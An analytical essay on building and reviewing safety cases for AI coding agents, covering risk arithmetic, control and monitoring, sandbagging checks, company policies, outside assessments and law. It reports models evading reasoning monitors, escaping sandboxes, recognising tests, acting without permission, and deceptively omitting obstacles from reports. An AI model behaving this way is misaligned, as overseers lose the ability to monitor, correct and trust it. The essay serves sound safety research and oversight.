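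So the predicted order is roughly right, but a developer doesn't move from one argument to the next all at once. The same agent may be able to break into ordinary software but not a fully protected target, while its ability in biology is uncertain. The coding agent's owner has to check each inability claim in the safety case separately and replace only those that no longer hold.

### What replaces a lost inability claim

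Suppose that an agent attempts to reach the protected server. Given an attempt, the risk is

$$P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{not stopped} \mid \text{able}).$$

If a company thinks there is a 2% chance that an agent can do harm, and its safeguards would fail to stop a capable agent 30% of the time, the risk is 0.6%. The company can accept mediocre safeguards because the agent probably lacks the skill to do harm.

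Once the agent is certainly able to do harm, the same safeguards leave a risk of 30%. To bring the risk back to 0.6%, the company has to make the chance that the agent goes unstopped fifty times lower, from 30% to 0.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail at most 30% of the time, the company can stage nine independent attempts and stop them all. To show that they fail at most 0.6% of the time, it has to stage about 500 and stop them all.

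| Chance that the agent is able | Highest acceptable chance that it goes unstopped | Staged attempts needed, all stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 6% | 49 |
| 50% | 1.2% | 249 |
| 100% | 0.6% | 498 |

A company needs to do most of the work on its safeguards earlier than it might expect. When the chance that the agent is able to do harm rises from 2% to 10%, the company still thinks the agent will very probably fail, but it already needs safeguards five times as good. If it waits for proof that the agent is dangerous, it will have to make the whole fiftyfold improvement at once. If it had only four weeks, as OpenAI did between suspecting a critical ability and confirming it, it would struggle even to run 500 realistic attempts.

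The 2% chance that the agent has an ability it failed to show is also usually the less certain of the two numbers. A company can measure how often its safeguards stop staged attempts, but it has to estimate this chance by judging its proxy tasks and elicitation. If the true chance is 6%, the risk is three times the estimate, even though the test results are the same.

### Why the two factors move together

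The calculation is too optimistic if the company estimates each factor separately, because an agent that is better at breaking into servers is probably also better at getting past monitors.

Suppose the company isn't sure how capable its agent is. There is a 2% chance that the agent is much stronger than the tests suggest. In that case it can certainly break in, and it would also evade the safeguards 90% of the time. Otherwise it can't break in, and it would evade the safeguards in about 29% of attempts. On average, the safeguards fail about 30% of the time, so a company that multiplies the averages gets the same 0.6% as before. But the only agent that can do the harm is the one that evades the safeguards 90% of the time, and the true risk is

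$$0.02 \times 0.90 = 1.8\%,$$

three times as high.

The company therefore needs to know how well its safeguards work against agents that can carry out the dangerous act. If the red team uses an agent that lacks the skill to break in, it may greatly overestimate the safeguards. The company can instead have a stronger model or a team of security experts play the attacker. Or it can give the attacking agent a working exploit and test only whether the agent can use it unnoticed.

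The same link appears between generations of models. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model at the "Critical" level in hacking, and it was much harder to monitor through its reasoning than the model before it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, reports that the newer model evades monitors of its reasoning even better in some tests. So a company that replaces its agent has to revise both factors upward. If ability becomes certain and the safeguards' failure rate rises from 30% to 45%, the risk given an attempt rises from 0.6% to 45%.

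Better monitors have the opposite effect. If a company upgrades the agent and the monitor together, METR's results suggest that the catch rate may hold steady. But a company that has lost an inability argument needs a large improvement. Suppose each new monitor halves the share of attempts that go unstopped, while each new agent raises it by half. Each generation then cuts the share by a quarter, and it would take fourteen generations to make it fifty times lower. If the company kept the same agent and improved only the monitors, it would take six.

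This is a reason to slow the agent's upgrades. The company can also cut the failure rate without better detection, by removing the agent's permissions or holding its outgoing files for checks. Such containment can lower the rate by a large amount in one step.

Using the strongest available model as the monitor also has drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. The company then needs to argue that the defending model is trustworthy, which is harder than it would be for a small, old model. The control argument may also begin to resemble a deference argument, because a company that can't follow its monitor's reasons for clearing a suspicious session is relying on an AI adviser's judgement.

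### Arguing without inability: Anthropic's sketches of 2024

Two years before OpenAI had to make this change, Anthropic published sketches of what a safety case might look like once a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause harm. The hypothetical developer in the sketches can't rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, sabotage the company's work, behave differently in tests than in use, or undermine the monitoring. This makes the problem circular, because the model might sabotage the tests that the developer would normally use to check it.

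The first sketch relies on reading the model's internal activity. The developer breaks this activity into features, patterns that tend to appear with a concept such as deception, then looks for those connected with sabotage and sorts them by how worrying they are. A feature for deception may also activate when the model reads a spy novel, so the system only highlights it to the user. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan should almost never activate during harmless work, so the system ends the session if it does. If features of this second kind appear more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

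To check for sandbagging, the developer tells the model either that it is being tested or that it is in unmonitored use, and strengthens the features associated with believing a statement so that the model believes what it is told. A model that sandbags should score higher when it believes nobody is testing it. In the sketch, the scores don't differ significantly, and the model never takes the opportunities to misbehave that the developer plants.

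To show that the method would detect a misaligned model, the developer trains three models to misbehave in different ways and checks that worrying features are active whenever they do. It also switches those features off and finds that the misbehaviour stops, which is evidence that the features help to cause it. The developer never uses the features in training, because a model trained to keep them inactive might learn to misbehave without them.

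These results are all imaginary and assume that the experiments turn out well. Of the other two sketches, one relies on control and the other on an analysis of what training gave the model an incentive to do. Anthropic's post concludes that none of the three fully deals with the risk of sabotage. The first sketch's weak point is probably its three misbehaving models. They represent kinds of misalignment that researchers thought of and knew how to produce, and a model that became misaligned by accident might look different inside.

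The sketches have still held up better than most predictions from 2024. OpenAI's monitoring system now screens agents with probes of their internal activity. The company also avoids grading a model's chain of thought in training, for the same reason that the sketch leaves the features out. Developers also now have models in which they can't rule out the relevant abilities. They still lack the validation, because using a probe to screen traffic every day doesn't show that it would detect a model that is trying to deceive it.

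### What OpenAI now relies on

OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, do not rely on a model being unable to do harm. The Indian Express lists their three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls alignment the first line of defence. It wants developers to avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking, to have both agents and people review the training data, and to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. It also wants them to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a level at which this blocks further progress.

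OpenAI recommends testing containment by having versions of the model still in training attack the sandboxes, so that the red team is about as capable as the agent it stands in for. The attackers should also attack every service that the model can reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. Monitoring should catch as much as possible, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can overwrite, since an agent that can edit its own records can defeat any later investigation.

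thezvi thinks that a company which fully did all this would be far ahead of current practice, but that it would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also objects that OpenAI doesn't count an attempt as an incident if the safeguards prevent it or the model calls it off. This matters for the arithmetic. A prevented attempt is the most direct evidence of how often the agent tries. A company that counts only harm sees the product of the two factors, how often the agent tries and how often it succeeds, and may take credit for good behaviour when its sandbox did the work.

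As an agent moves from research to internal use, weight also shifts from sandboxes to alignment tests and monitoring. After release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and large-scale misalignment.

The shift makes sense because a model in training can usually do its work without the live internet, so the company can isolate it while it may still be learning to behave well. But staff want a finished model to use the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. IT Home, a Chinese technology site that summarised the post, reports that at this stage OpenAI mainly wants to prevent agents from getting around restrictions, taking data out or sending sensitive information to an unauthorised destination.

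A single model now moves through the progression described in 2024 within a few months. OpenAI assumes the worst about the model in training, then gives its good behaviour more weight as it gains access. The coding agent is at the stage where this matters most, because it has access to restricted files, an internet connection and permission to do real work. The danger is that OpenAI relaxes containment because the model behaved well in alignment tests, when it did so because it recognised the tests.

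OpenAI also used alignment evidence to decide whether to train. In August 2026, after pausing some of its training, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold so that smaller runs could first provide "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security. An outside assessment that was agreed in November has a similar emphasis. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will examine four claims, none of which is that the models are incapable of subversion. Three concern conduct: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, and that models haven't attempted it in internal use. The fourth is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

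### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 policy already required more than tests of ability. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that, at one of the policy's levels, the company had to make "an affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and roadmaps for future safeguards. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

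A risk report is closer to a safety case than a list of thresholds is, because the company has to explain how its evidence bears on the remaining risk. Anthropic relied partly on weak deception abilities in its 2025 pilot report, but warned of sandbagging in its 2026 report. If sandbagging may have lowered the ability scores in a report, the argument depends more on evidence about the model's goals and on monitoring.

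But in a strict safety case, a system without an adequate argument doesn't run, and the change to the pause pledge removes that consequence. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report that it lacked adequate safeguards and continue because a competitor was close behind. At least once, it has been more cautious than the policy requires. The Greek magazine InfoCom (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

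Google DeepMind has kept more of the older structure, in which ability tests come first and determine what happens next. If a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch, with "detailed analyses demonstrating how risks have been reduced to manageable levels", as quoted by Winsome Marketing. The company's internal safety councils approve the response.

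This saves effort on clearly weak models, but it makes the whole system depend on ability tests at the point where they are least reliable. A model that sandbags, or improves sharply between two rounds of testing, would never trigger the review. Google has relied more on monitoring since the Argon results weakened its argument that its models are poor at stealth, so all three companies now combine control with some evidence of good behaviour. They differ mainly in what triggers the extra work, which is a test result at Google DeepMind, a regular report at Anthropic, and both the stage a model has reached and its measured ability at OpenAI.

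### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. In a quote reported by thezvi, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

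OpenAI treated the model's tendencies alone as a reason not to release it, and did not say that the model had a dangerous new ability. That reasoning makes sense only if the company was relying on good behaviour to keep the risk down. A company that relied only on control would have had no reason to stop, because a control argument already assumes the worst about the agent's intentions.

The decision is stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about its ability to verify that a model is trustworthy. A bad result on an alignment test is easier to believe than a good one, because a deceptive model has a reason to appear honest and little reason to appear dishonest. In OpenAI's study of tests and real use, its models behaved worse in the test, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have done better in use than its scores suggested. But a company that wrongly holds back a model loses some revenue and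 time, while one that wrongly trusts a model may not find out until the model has caused harm.

Commercial reasons also supported the decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An agent that lies about its work is a poor product even if it never does anything dangerous. The decision would be harder for a model that customers love and that shows signs of deception only in rare, artificial tests.

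OpenAI kept the base model and planned to train it further, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which have related problems. According to Infobae, they more often leave obstacles out of reports on their work than GPT-6 Astra did, and they were initially easier to talk out of their rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse requests and is still investigating the omissions.

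OpenAI may well be right that GPT-6.1 Astra was too deceptive to release and GPT-6.2 Astra is not. A reviewer could confirm this only if OpenAI had set a limit on deception before it saw the results. Without such a limit, a company can treat a regression as decisive when a release is easy to skip and as minor when it isn't. The coding agent's owner could avoid this by writing down, before testing a new model, how many false reports per thousand tasks would stop the upgrade.

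OpenAI has also relied mainly on a model's behaviour to justify releasing it. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorised research into security flaws, so OpenAI can hardly argue that it lacks hacking ability. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company trained it to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised, and built a safety test that draws on the Hugging Face incident. The test addresses a real failure, but the argument also requires the model to stay within bounds in situations unlike that incident, and when the authorised target is connected to others that would be easier to attack.

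### Keeping models below the thresholds

One response is to keep relying mainly on evidence that a model cannot do harm, and to hold the model back when that evidence fails. This is attractive because nobody has to know what the model wants or whether a monitor will understand it. Developers have already accepted the principle of holding models back. METR compared their safety policies and found that the policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when a company's safeguards are insufficient.

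OpenAI made a related proposal at the end of 2026. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far more capable than the people trying to understand it. If they are right, a system's trustworthiness alone can't replace a limit on its ability.

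A limit would be hard to apply in practice. It needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. A single measure of general ability would still be a poor guide to dangerous skills, because GPT-6.2 Sol compares very differently with Astra in hacking than in AI research.

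Competition makes it expensive for one company to stop alone, which is why OpenAI wants common standards. A limit also can't restore an inability argument that no longer holds. Current models have already passed the thresholds for hacking ordinary software, and engineers want a coding agent that is good at finding flaws. The case for a limit is strongest for abilities that few legitimate users need, such as designing novel weapons, because a company can hold a model back or remove the relevant knowledge without losing much of the product's value.

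OpenAI's proposal for the first threshold depends on control. The company wants the criteria to focus on monitorability because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they improve. This rule would let developers build more capable models as long as they could show that they could still monitor them.

### Control for an interim, or trust in the end

The case for relying on control is that it can be tested now. A company can stage attacks, count how many its safeguards stop, and fix what fails, without first determining the model's true goals. Monitoring also produces evidence for the later argument. Anthropic points out that catching a model misbehaving would let developers correct their procedures and warn others that some kinds of training cause severe misalignment.

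How long the interim can last depends on how often the safeguards fail. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, calls control a fine additional layer of defence but rejects it as a medium- or long-term solution for models that are known to break out of restrictions to finish a task. He worries that a company will fix each incident as it comes and leave the cause in place while the models get better at escaping. Agents got out of their sandboxes in both the July and September 2026 incidents, which gives his worry some support, although OpenAI responded much faster the second time. It would be reasonable to rely on control as long as the safeguards' failure rate in staged attacks by the current agent stays below a stated limit, and to stop using the agent for that work when it doesn't.

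People who regard trustworthiness as unavoidable can point to the fiftyfold gap. If the best safeguards a company can build still let 6% of attempts through, and its limit is 0.6%, it can meet that limit only by showing that the agent makes a serious attempt in at most one deployment window out of ten. The company can't close the gap by isolating its agents, because useful agents need broad access.

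The argument isn't ready. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to test the agent's behaviour reliably in a wide variety of circumstances, and to show that it will stay the same during the deployment window. But real use may differ from the tests, for example because thousands of users put far more effort into getting round the model's rules than the testers did. An input too rare to appear in any test may also turn up in use and cause a disastrous failure. Clymer and colleagues also describe a more targeted argument, that a model would cause a catastrophe only if it were pretending to be aligned while it waited for a good opportunity, and that it isn't pretending. They expected this argument to need fundamental advances in research, and it becomes even harder to make when models recognise tests more often.

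For an agent like ours in late 2026, the company can't choose just one of these positions. If it uses a model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra, it should drop the claim that the agent can't break into the server, unless the server is as well defended as the targets that no model has cracked. The company never had an inability argument for the files the agent can already open. If its limit is 0.6% and the best attack its red team can find gets through 3% of the time, it has to show that the chance of any serious attempt in the six months is at most 20%.

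If the engineers run 100,000 sessions in that time, that limit allows only about two attempts per million sessions. To support such a rate from experience alone, the company would need about 1.3 million comparable sessions without an attempt, and it would have to be sure that the monitors hadn't missed one. If it held more of the agent's outgoing traffic for checks and this halved the best attack's success rate to 1.5%, it could accept a 40% chance of an attempt and would need fewer than 600,000 sessions. Halving the success rate again, to 0.75%, would raise the acceptable chance to 80% and reduce the sessions needed to fewer than 190,000, which is less than a year of the company's own use.

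## How much confidence a safety case earns and who checks it

Suppose the coding agent's owner reports in its safety case that the chance of a leak over six months is below 0.6%. A board member deciding whether to approve the agent also needs to know how likely the reasoning behind this figure is to be right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and the confidence it deserves. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and her record shows that such predictions come true 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the reliability of her forecasts, separately from what she forecasts.

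A low claimed risk is worth little if confidence in the argument is also low. Say the board member is 77% confident in the reasoning and thinks that, if it is wrong, the chance of a leak could be 10%. The overall risk is then

$$0.77\times 0.6\% + 0.23\times 10\% \approx 2.8\%,$$

more than four times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. At 99% confidence the total would be about 0.7%. A developer can sometimes gain confidence by claiming less, because "a leak is very unlikely" is easier to defend than "a leak is impossible".

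### How doubts add up

The 77% is what a short and fairly good argument might earn. Take one small branch of the coding agent's claim tree:

- Claim: the safeguards stop any direct upload of a restricted file.
  - All of the agent's outgoing traffic passes through one gateway.
  - The gateway holds every file until a monitor clears it.
  - The monitor recognises restricted files, including disguised ones.
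  - The agent cannot change the gateway or the monitor.
  - The red team's best attack is at least as good as the agent's.

The claim needs all five premises. If the company is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, its confidence in all five is

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%.$$

Being 95% sure of a claim that rests on five independent premises requires being about 99% sure of each one. Independence matters less than one might think. If each premise is 95% certain, confidence in the claim ranges from 75%, if no two premises ever fail together, to 95%, if they always fail together.

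Barrett and colleagues did this calculation for one small part of the much larger cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim in this part is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take its AI offline within seven days, and it rests on seven separate judgements. With invented but not absurd values between 60% and 90% for each judgement, confidence in the claim was about 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. Reaching 95% would take about 99.3% confidence in each judgement.

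Such results come partly from the method. Every added premise lowers the overall confidence, so a team that spells out ten assumptions looks less certain than one that leaves eight of them unstated. The calculation also treats the premises as equally important and assumes that the claim fails if any one of them is false.

A developer can recover much of the lost confidence by adding a second argument for the same claim. If two arguments each have a 77% chance of holding and their failures are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one holds. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest looking for arguments that rely on different mechanisms.

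### What to use instead of a single number

Barrett and colleagues still use probabilities, but give them a smaller role. They use Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in which reviewers check that the argument is logically sound before anyone assigns a percentage. An unresolved defeater, or reason why a claim may fail, leaves that claim and every claim above it "unsupported". For example, if nobody has worked out whether the agent can reach the gateway's settings, the company can't hide that gap in an average.

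The company can then use numbers to decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues score each doubt by adding the chance that it is justified to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort needed. In their example, the doubt that a developer would notice a new kind of attack within a day scores 1.38. The doubt that managers under commercial pressure would take the product offline scores 0.85, so the team starts with detection. The inputs are hypothetical, and the ranking depends on how the team weights them. Still, the claim that one doubt matters more than another is easier to defend than the claim that the whole case is 93% certain.

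When the team does need a probability, someone has to estimate it. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds. Outsiders can rerun the procedure and see the reasons given, which they can't do with a manager's hunch. But the estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake.

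A developer who relies on monitoring to catch novel attacks after release has to assess the risk that the monitoring fails, which is hard to do without knowing what the attacks are. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience in such cases, so that the system can withstand a surprise. They also report Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to use absolute probabilities with caution and mainly for less critical systems, which implies that confidence figures are least reliable for the most dangerous AI systems.

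### The criticism from safety engineering

A more basic complaint from safety engineers, made in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), is that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case's name and prestige but left out much of the method. In established industries, a team starts the safety case when development begins and maintains it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Clymer and colleagues, for example, tie their case to a deployment window.

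Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because engineers made a long series of decisions that reduced the chance of failure, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. By analogy, an AI developer should record why it removed some material from the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues would also include evidence about the organisation. Researchers at AISI have implied that arguments from a company's culture and training apply only to weak systems. Feakins and colleagues think the opposite may be true, because the less anyone understands a powerful system, the more its safety depends on the people running it.

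One of their smaller objections is that the template by Goemans and colleagues goes straight from its claim about novel cyberattacks to evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. They also ask why a badly specified goal should count as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. None of the AI safety case work they list had been through formal peer review.

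They illustrate their alternative with a worked case whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that goal they place two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each event, they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and they give evidence under every goal.

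The CBRN hazard also shows how developers reduce risk in steps. A model learns about CBRN weapons from its training data, and the developer can't remove every relevant passage from so much text. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also adds guardrails and teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more work. That person may also have to accept side effects, since training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

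The case demonstrates a method, using published research rather than results for a particular model. Its evidence is stronger for pathogens than for deceptive alignment, because a developer can at least test a model's knowledge of pathogens. The evidence on deceptive alignment includes OpenAI and Apollo Research's experiment on covert actions, whose results may partly reflect models recognising the tests. A better-structured safety case would still have this problem, but the problem would be easier to find.

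AI developers can reply that carmakers and aircraft software companies have detailed standards that specify how much checking a given level of danger requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent. Engineers also have a tested theory of how metal fatigues, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behavior. Feakins and colleagues concede much of this. They call the lack of agreed safety requirements one of the hardest problems and expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

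The reply explains why developers rely so heavily on tests of finished models, but it is no excuse for missing records. The coding agent's owner can keep a hazard log without a theory of neural networks. The log would list each known way a file could leak, who is responsible for addressing it and what they have done about it. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines already extend safety documentation into development.

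### Arguing towards the wanted conclusion

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to launch the product, and the format encourages it to collect reasons to allow the launch. This went badly wrong with the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that mattered. Feakins and colleagues take the term "paper safety" from his review to describe cases that only rubber-stamp a decision.

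Feakins and colleagues report a similar worry about AI from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that making a safety case properly involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development. That is true in the ideal, but the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be made properly.

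As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers weigh the safety case against a "risk case", in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea's originators meant them to replace safety cases. This seems a weak objection to using both, because a ministry may have good reasons not to rename and rewrite all its safety documents and still benefit from having a team argue the other side.

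Barrett and colleagues recommend something close to a risk case when they call for challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit task is to find flaws. For the coding agent, a second team might spend a month writing the most convincing account it can of how a restricted file could get out. It would need the same logs, code and test results as the team arguing that the agent is safe. It should also report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on launching on time.

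### Reviewers from outside

METR has reviewed developers' risk reports, including Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. An outside reviewer can therefore accept a developer's conclusion about risk and still have less confidence in the argument than the developer does.

A reviewer's own work can also be uncertain. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face incident during three visits to OpenAI totalling six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation has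 sued OpenAI.) The investigators established in six days that about 700 agents had joined an attack, but nobody could audit a whole company in that time.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer engagements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the engagements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

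Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, in two stages with a public report on each. They will assess the four claims already mentioned: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

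These four claims would make a respectable branch of a safety case, but they depend on one another. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record of internal use is poor evidence that no model attempted subversion. And if Apollo were 95% confident in each claim and its doubts were independent, it would be only 81% confident that all four were true.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can choose what to investigate within that run. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of the monitors, without settling its scope. OpenAI acknowledged that the work on the training run covers less than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Their omission matters because, ITPro reports, California's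 attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff will see some of OpenAI's safety case documents. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would cover how test results affect release decisions. But Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include the coding agent in our example.

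Goodfire studies models' internal activity and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although some will be published. thezvi calls this close to contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust OpenAI's claims more.

### Redactions and access

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

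Apollo's rights to describe its own limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", help readers judge how far to trust its conclusions. Suppose Apollo concludes that training did not reward subversion, and OpenAI removes the training records that support this. Readers can't check the conclusion, but they at least know to lower their confidence in it. The rights don't help with questions that Apollo couldn't ask because it lacked access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff assessors may speak to.

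The terms may also delay bad news. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix flaws before publication. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that others could exploit. But for a safety case, the report should still describe the flaw as the assessors found it, because a company that needed outsiders to find one flaw has probably missed others.

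The main complaint is that Sam Altman promised more. In September he pledged that independent evaluators would have access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make someone hesitate to report that a safety rule is being ignored.

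Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One is Mikita Balesni, first author on the paper about safety cases for scheming. thezvi, who quotes them, adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Some assessors seem to agree that the assessments are limited. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". It also reports that Transluce doesn't consider its own access similar to an employee's.

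OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It did give outsiders training data, unreleased models and monitoring records that few had seen before. Still, an assessor who sees only what the company has agreed to show can confirm particular claims in a safety case but can't easily discover that the case left something out. A risk case is meant to find such omissions, which requires wider access.

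### What the law requires

Of the main rules on frontier AI in Europe and the United States, only the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something close to a safety case. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models before putting it on the market. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold and explain how the company decided to proceed. In many cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators.

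Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the code is one way to show that they have done so. The justification goes to a regulator, so the public may see only a summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which could include use as coding agents. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but it doesn't require developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.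 A company with lax thresholds can comply by describing them accurately. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage, so a leaked customer file would not qualify.

California's rules on redaction resemble Apollo's terms. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can while still protecting that information. It must keep the full version for five years.

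The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have needed some argument that its risk was reasonable. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped that ban. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

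Illinois also requires an outside audit, whereas California relies largely on the developer's own account. Requiring an audit does not by itself require the developer to justify that its system is safe. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the company can pass with a framework that permits too much. To judge whether the evidence supports the company's safety claims, as a safety case reviewer does, an auditor would need the access that OpenAI's assessors lack.

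On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published proposals for mandatory testing and for embedded evaluators. An organisation like Apollo currently has to negotiate with the company it is assessing, and a legal right of access would change that. Mandatory tests would change less unless the law also required developers to explain why passing them is enough.
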